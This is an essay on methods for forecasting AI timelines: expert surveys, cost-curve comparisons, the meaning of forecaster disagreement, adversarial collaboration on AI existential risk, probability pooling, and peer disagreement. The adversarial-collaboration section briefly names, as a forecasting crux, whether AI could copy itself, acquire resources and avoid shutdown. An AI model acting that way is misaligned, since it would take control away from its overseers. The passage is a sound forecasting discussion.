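The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, run from 20 April to 11 May. Its respondents belong to a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the panel's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, and the others did very well on a public forecasting site.

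The milestone was a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it could cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition is more precise than those in the researcher survey, and it leaves out physical work. But a footnote in the same article describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard.

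Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median probability was 80% in both groups. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The condition makes these years earlier than unconditional medians would be. Multiplying the two expert medians gives a 40% chance by 2050, and the unconditional chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median year. The question also adds uncertainty about how the panel will vote, which has nothing to do with AI.

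The typical expert's own range is wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that the milestone arrives this century. These figures describe the uncertainty within one person's forecast and don't show how far the experts' medians differ. The article doesn't report that spread, or any quartiles for superforecasters.

Two other answers imply how fast forecasters expected the time horizon to grow. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, and gave even odds that the horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so each would take roughly two and a half years or more. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028, which implies a much smaller slowdown.

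An expert might have reasons to predict a slowdown, such as limits on spending, but a fourfold slowdown starting within months is hard to defend. It seems more likely that people answered the two questions separately. An interviewer could have shown them the implied doubling times and let them revise one answer or explain the slowdown, as happens in the third SSHAC workshop. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already covered almost all of the increase that experts had expected for the rest of the year.

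### Experts against cost curves

For costs, unlike milestones, forecasters can already compare experts with statistical models on known outcomes. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) did this for six energy technologies. It compared actual 2019 costs with experts' past probability forecasts and with forecasts generated by models using only the data available at various past dates, as in the hindcasts of hardware trends. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the comparison included four model-based methods, which made cost depend on either time or cumulative installed capacity.

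The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. Meng and colleagues also forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Narrow ranges that often miss are the usual sign of overconfidence, though a range can also miss because its centre is wrong.

The central forecasts from every method, whether based on experts or models, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Verdolini (2021), who co-wrote the study, says the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Even the statistical models that beat the experts were therefore vulnerable to a change in the process that generated their data. The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the six technologies shared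 many of the same policies and the comparison used a single final year.

The result probably carries over to chip prices, which have a long record and a simple measure of success. If the random walk fitted to Epoch AI's chip data is correct, and an expert used Epoch AI's growth range as a 90% range for the next five years, the outcome would fall outside it more than half the time. A forecaster should therefore start with a range as wide as the record supports and require experts to justify a narrower one. Experts can contribute more on possible breaks, such as an export ban or the end of gains from smaller number formats, because a price series contains little information about events that have not happened before.

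The result applies less well to milestone dates, because there is no series of past arrivals from which to build the competing model. It still suggests that experts' ranges for these dates are too narrow. The energy experts also underestimated progress, but AI forecasts should not be routinely corrected for this. The energy experts did not foresee a particular wave of policy and investment, whereas AI forecasters already know about the investment boom and could next be surprised by its end.

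### Questions experts can answer better

Experts may do better with questions about the technology as it is now. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a component's design is and how much customisation it needs. The analyst then uses past data on similar technologies to turn these ratings into a distribution of learning rates. In tests on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with the actual costs. For AI, engineers might rate how cleanly a research task can be checked, and the analyst might then use past data to estimate how fast AI improves on tasks of that type. Nobody yet has enough data on different kinds of research work to make that estimate well.

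Conditional questions can reveal more about an expert's model than a date does. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI would progress and affect society given particular hypothetical results. For policy, Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend forecasting how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

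A forecaster could ask an expert twice when AI will reach a one-month time horizon, first assuming that compute keeps growing at its present rate and then assuming that its growth halves in 2028. Whitfill and colleagues' model gives 2029 and 2033 under roughly these conditions. From the difference between the expert's two dates, the forecaster can estimate how strongly the expert thinks progress depends on compute and compare that estimate with data. If the expert gives the same date twice, the forecaster can ask whether the expert expects AI research to need little extra compute or had not considered the connection.

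## Disagreement between forecasters and how to combine them

Experts will give different dates however carefully they are interviewed. A decision-maker who wants a single distribution has to work out what the differences mean and then choose a way to average the forecasts. The spread between forecasters can misstate how uncertain the future is, though people often use it as a measure because it is easy to calculate. Forecasters who rely on the same method can agree closely and all be wrong. Two forecasters whose medians are ten years apart may each have a range of forty years, so neither would be much surprised if the other turned out to be right.

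### Agreement and error

In *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, Lahiri and Sheng (2010) split each economic forecaster's error into a shock common to all forecasters and a part specific to that forecaster. Only the specific parts make forecasts differ, so total uncertainty is the disagreement among forecasters plus the variance of the common shocks.

For any set of past forecasts, a similar formula holds exactly:

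average squared error = (outcome − mean forecast)² + average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

Disagreement between models can be much smaller than their error. In 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum ran ten oil models whose forecasts for 1986 averaged $39 a barrel, with a standard deviation of about $7. The actual price was $13. The models' average squared error was the squared error of their mean forecast, 26² = 676, plus the variance between them, about 53. Someone who judged the uncertainty by the spread between the models would have captured only 7% of that total.

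Lahiri and Sheng conclude that disagreement is a more reliable proxy for uncertainty when the environment is stable and the forecast horizon is short. In stable periods, the variance of common shocks is roughly constant, so a rise in disagreement does indicate a rise in uncertainty. Over longer horizons, more common shocks accumulate, and the spread between forecasters need not grow with them. AI timelines are long-range forecasts in an unstable environment, so disagreement is a poor proxy for their uncertainty. Forecasters can also converge because they read one another's work, which narrows the spread without reducing the shocks.

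### Should disagreement widen the combined forecast?

Suppose ten forecasters face a common shock with a variance of 1, and each adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Each forecaster's expected squared error is then 2. Averaging the ten forecasts reduces the variance from the independent errors to 0.1, so the mean forecast's expected squared error is 1.1.

Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that a policymaker should treat the uncertainty of a combined forecast as that of a forecaster drawn at random from the group. This uncertainty is larger because it includes the disagreement between forecasters. Their reasons include that model averaging treats differences between models the same way, and that central banks publish ranges around their forecasts and lose credibility if outcomes keep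 falling outside them.

However, mixing the forecasters' distributions can overstate uncertainty because it counts their personal errors twice, once in the variances they report and again in their disagreement. If all ten forecasters honestly report a variance of 2, mixing adds the disagreement of 0.9 and gives a variance of 2.9, although the mean forecast's squared error is 1.1. Some econometricians have therefore removed the disagreement term, which improved their forecasts of inflation.

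The right choice depends on whether the personal errors are independent. Errors from misread data and rough arithmetic tend to cancel as the group grows. But if half the group believes that a trend is straight and the other half believes that it is curved, the members of each half share the same error, and adding more of them does not cancel it. It is therefore worth finding out why forecasts differ before combining them.

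### What AI forecasters disagree about

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Prediction platforms choose narrower milestones because they need questions they can settle, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier.

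Forecasters still disagree widely when they use the same definition. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely it was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

Forecasters may also disagree because they rely on different data. In a trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A forecaster who interviewed those programmers and one who timed them would have disagreed about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down.

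Forecasters who accept the same equations can still reach different forecasts if they choose different parameter values. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model with different inputs, and their median dates for an automated coder were two years apart. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to study because they can swap inputs one at a time and see which ones matter.

Disagreements about structure are harder. Sarma and colleagues identify three main questions: whether more compute and data will be enough for general intelligence, how fast capabilities will improve once AI does AI research, and how fast the economy will absorb them. Different answers lead to several typical positions.

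| Position | Main structural claim | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current methods suffice, and AI speeds up its own development | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling continues, but AI also needs new architectures | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning meets fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
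| Economic sceptic | Capabilities may come quickly, but deployment is slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The economic sceptic's date is for a different event, so averaging it with the others would be a mistake. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers study the models behind the forecasts instead of averaging them. For the question about scaling, they say it would help to know whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle genuinely new kinds of task, since both sides already expect benchmark scores to rise.

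*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, similarly sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Moral premises can justify different policies but not different forecast dates.

### Eight weeks of argument

If forecasters disagree because they have not heard each other's arguments, discussion should bring them closer. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

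The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts in the field. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

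The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but argument may have contributed little to that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. For example, suppose someone gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of some reassuring result, and would lower their forecast to 6.2% after that result. Without it, their forecast must rise to 29.7%, so that the average weighted by the chance of each outcome remains 25%. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much the question matters to their forecast.

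One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics and a negative one would reassure the concerned group, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

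Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains, and Rosenberg and colleagues list this disagreement among the main causes of the gap. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. The groups gave similar chances of a severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

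Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These differences are structural, and few observations before 2030 bear on them.

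The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often ordinary forecasters would converge. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier, larger tournament. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move specialists or superforecasters towards each other.

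Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses from participating scholars indicated a change of belief, 24% indicated no change, and 41% indicated that the matter was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study together and look at the result, but forecasters can't run an experiment to settle a disagreement about the year 2100.

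### Two ways to pool

When forecasters still disagree, a formula can combine their forecasts. One such formula, the linear pool, takes a weighted average of their probabilities, which is the same calculation as averaging over models.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds of an event are p/(1 − p). With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n).

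Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. The linear pool averages the probabilities and gives 25.5%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1/99 and 1, which is about 0.10, or a probability of 9%. The 1% forecast lowers the logarithmic pool more because odds are sensitive to small changes near zero: moving from 1% to 2% doubles the odds, while moving from 50% to 51% raises them by only about 4%. For the final medians in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, the linear pool gives 10% and the logarithmic pool gives 1.7%.

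For moderate probabilities the choice matters little. Forecasts of 20% and 50% pool to 35% or 33%.

One way to compare the pools is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. The scores for the forecasts of 1% and 50% are as follows.

| | Average of the two forecasters | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
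| Event happens | −2.65 | −1.37 | −2.39 |
| Event does not happen | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.10 |

Both pools score better than the average forecaster whether or not the event occurs. The linear pool scores much better than the other pool if the event occurs and somewhat worse if it doesn't, so it does better on average if the true chance is above 16%. Krüger (2012), in *Jensen’s Inequality and the Success of Linear Prediction Pools*, finds that linear pools also forecast key economic variables well under two other scoring rules. But economic forecasters see their results every quarter, so this success may not carry over to one-time events.

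For whole timelines, the linear pool averages the probability densities. The logarithmic pool raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. If two equally weighted forecasters give normal distributions centred on 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, the linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11.2 years. The logarithmic pool is a single normal distribution centred on 2040, with a standard deviation of 5 years.

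| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2040 | 2040 |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 years | 5 years |
| Chance before 2030 | 25% | 2% |
| Chance between 2038 and 2042 | 5% | 31% |
| Chance after 2050 | 25% | 2% |

Each forecaster gives the years from 2038 to 2042 a chance of about 5%, yet the logarithmic pool gives them 31%.

### Rival models and noisy readings

If the forecasters hold rival models, the linear pool is the better choice. One forecaster may think that AI will soon accelerate its own development, while the other thinks that AI needs a new paradigm first. At most one is right, and neither model supports a forecast of 2040. The linear pool gives each model some probability of being right and keeps its forecast intact, as model averaging does in statistics.

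The logarithmic pool suits forecasters who share a model and evidence but make some errors in interpreting the evidence. If one person's odds are twice the correct value and another's are half of it, the geometric mean of their odds is correct, while averaging their probabilities gives too high a probability for a rare event. An approximate example is two analysts who fit the same trend to the same benchmark and get slightly different slopes.

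The gap between forecasts can help show which case applies. If the forecasts centred on 2030 and 2050 were unbiased and had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 years each, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 7 years. A gap of 20 years or more would then occur only about once in 200 cases. Either the forecasters are using different models or at least one of them is badly overconfident, and a narrow peak at 2040 doesn't make sense in either case.

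The pools also differ in how they handle news. Suppose the forecasters who gave 1% and 50% learn something that is four times as likely if the event is coming than if it is not. The logarithmic pool gives 29% whether they update before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 42% if they update first and 58% if they pool first. Updating the linear pool's weights as well removes this discrepancy. The news was more likely on the second forecaster's view, so that forecaster's weight should rise from 50% to 71%, and updating first then also gives 58%. Anyone who uses a linear pool for rival models should therefore revise the weights as evidence arrives.

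The logarithmic pool has its own inconsistency. For the two normal timelines, it gives a 16% chance of arrival before 2035 if the analyst pools the whole distributions, but 8% if the analyst pools only the two forecasters' probabilities for that date. A single forecaster who gives zero also forces the pool to zero. This would be a serious problem with a saturating trend, which almost never reaches a distant milestone.

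### Extremising

Either pool can give a forecast that is too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three forecasters start at even odds, and each finds a separate clue that favours the event by 3 to 1. Each will say 75%, and both pools will give 75%. Someone who knew all three clues would have odds of 27 to 1, or 96%.

Extremising corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability away from 50%. In the example, the right power is 3. If all three forecasters had found the same clue, the right power would be 1, since 75% would already reflect everything they knew. Real groups fall between these two cases, and a power of 1.5, for example, would give 84%.

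The correction also depends on where the forecasters started. If the forecasters who said 1% and 50% both started at 50% and then found separate evidence, the combined forecast is 1%, because the second forecaster's evidence didn't change the odds. If both started at 10%, the second forecaster's evidence was strong enough to raise the probability to 50%, and the combined forecast is 8%.

AI forecasters mostly see the same benchmarks and read the same essays, so they have little separate evidence to combine. Extremising is easier to justify when forecasters have seen different private data, such as the internal records of different companies. Extremising a timeline also narrows it. If the forecasters disagree about structure, this would remove unresolved uncertainty.

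### The case for broad timelines

In the 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a wide distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years ahead.

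His first premise is that well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable. Someone who gives a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally capable people see the matter more clearly, though they do about half the time. With the two normal timelines, putting 80% of the weight on the forecaster who expects 2030 still gives the linear pool a standard deviation of 9.4 years. The standard deviation falls below 6 years only if the other forecaster gets less than 3% of the weight.

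The second premise is that many experts have broad distributions themselves. Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

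The second premise, if true, is nearly enough for the conclusion without the first, because a linear pool of broad distributions is broad even if they all agree. But some experts may already have widened their ranges to allow for one another's views, and adding the disagreement between them would then count it twice. One forecaster who replied to Ord described trying to avoid this by giving probabilities closer to their own view, before deferring to anyone. Deferring would have widened their distribution a bit and made its median later.

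Ord also suggests that a mixture (a linear pool) of three experts' 2023 forecasts would be a reasonable distribution to adopt. A logarithmic pool of the same forecasts would generally be narrower, so his conclusion depends partly on assuming that the experts hold rival views rather than making noisy estimates from shared evidence. The evidence on AI forecasters' disagreements supports this assumption.

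**Experts are not independent.** Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. If the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.6, their average is only as accurate as that of 1.6 independent forecasters. This correlation is a good reason to distrust the centre of a pool, and to avoid giving a large community more weight simply because it publishes more forecasts. A shared error doesn't appear in the spread between forecasters, so correlation doesn't justify a narrower range, and the true uncertainty may be wider than the pool's.

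Ord's argument needs experts of comparable reliability, so the objection that some experts deserve more weight is right in principle, but the better experts are hard to identify. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers relative to superforecasters, and cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which the dates experts predicted looked no different from those of non-experts. New evidence can still justify changing the weights. For example, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up supports models in which AI accelerates research, and keeping the weights from 2023 would ignore that finding.

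**Work may matter most if AI comes soon.** The forecaster who replied to Ord accepted that distributions should be wide but objected to his practical advice, and thought most people should still prepare for early arrival. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for, and preparations for an early date tend to stay useful if AI arrives late. Ord argues that a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value, because he gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first. The critic gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. By the same reasoning, the book would keep only half its expected value.

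At Ord's odds, a project that pays off only if AI arrives within five years must have a payoff more than four times as large as that of a project that helps only if AI comes later to be the better choice. It may well have one, since Ord agrees that current neglect makes early work more valuable. But planners should include that extra value in their estimate of the project's payoff, without raising the probability of early AI. Otherwise, a decision to prepare for AI in 2028 can look like a prediction that it will arrive then. Ord thinks much of the public disagreement arises this way, because some people emphasise early dates for their stakes while others emphasise later dates as more likely.

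### When a peer disagrees

Ord's first premise resembles a position in the philosophical debate on peer disagreement. A peer is someone with the same evidence and equal skill at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally reliable in the past, but this time one gets $43 a head and the other $45. Most people agree that each friend should become much less confident in their answer, even the one who did the sum correctly.

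Adam Elga generalises this into the equal weight view. If I thought beforehand that my friend and I were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, finding that we disagree gives me no reason to favour my own answer. Applied to rival models of AI progress, this reasoning leads to a linear pool with equal weights rather than a compromise date halfway between the forecasts, because each forecaster is equally likely to be the one who is right.

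Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person correctly arrives at 20% while the other misreads it and arrives at 80%. If both have to move to 50%, the quality of their reasoning makes no difference. Kelly thinks a peer's opinion is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. His view seems right when someone can check the reasoning. When a physicist showed that the AI 2027 model implied implausible research speeds for 2022, the right response was to correct the formula, because averaging the old and corrected results would have kept half the error.

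Few disagreements about AI timelines can be settled by checking a formula. Elga limits his view in messier cases, such as a dispute about abortion between people who also disagree about many related questions. From their own point of view, each person then has grounds to deny that the other is a peer. The participants in the adversarial collaboration may have reasoned this way. They often treated their own peers as informative, since one of the strongest cruxes for each group was whether those peers would change their minds. But they hardly changed their own forecasts after learning the other group's in detail.

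Rational people with different priors can know each other's forecasts perfectly and still disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people with identical priors cannot disagree about probabilities if their probabilities and rationality are common knowledge. The assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and it fails for people who begin with different views about how fast the world changes.

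Christensen argues that reasons for dismissing a peer must be independent of the dispute, so one forecaster can't conclude that another is unreliable just because they disagree. A forecaster could apply this test by setting the others' weights before seeing their predicted dates, using only evidence such as their record on short-term questions and whether their models reproduce the past. For AI timelines, this evidence is too limited to justify giving most serious forecasters a weight near zero. It may still justify unequal weights, and the forecaster should publish the weights so that readers can substitute their own.
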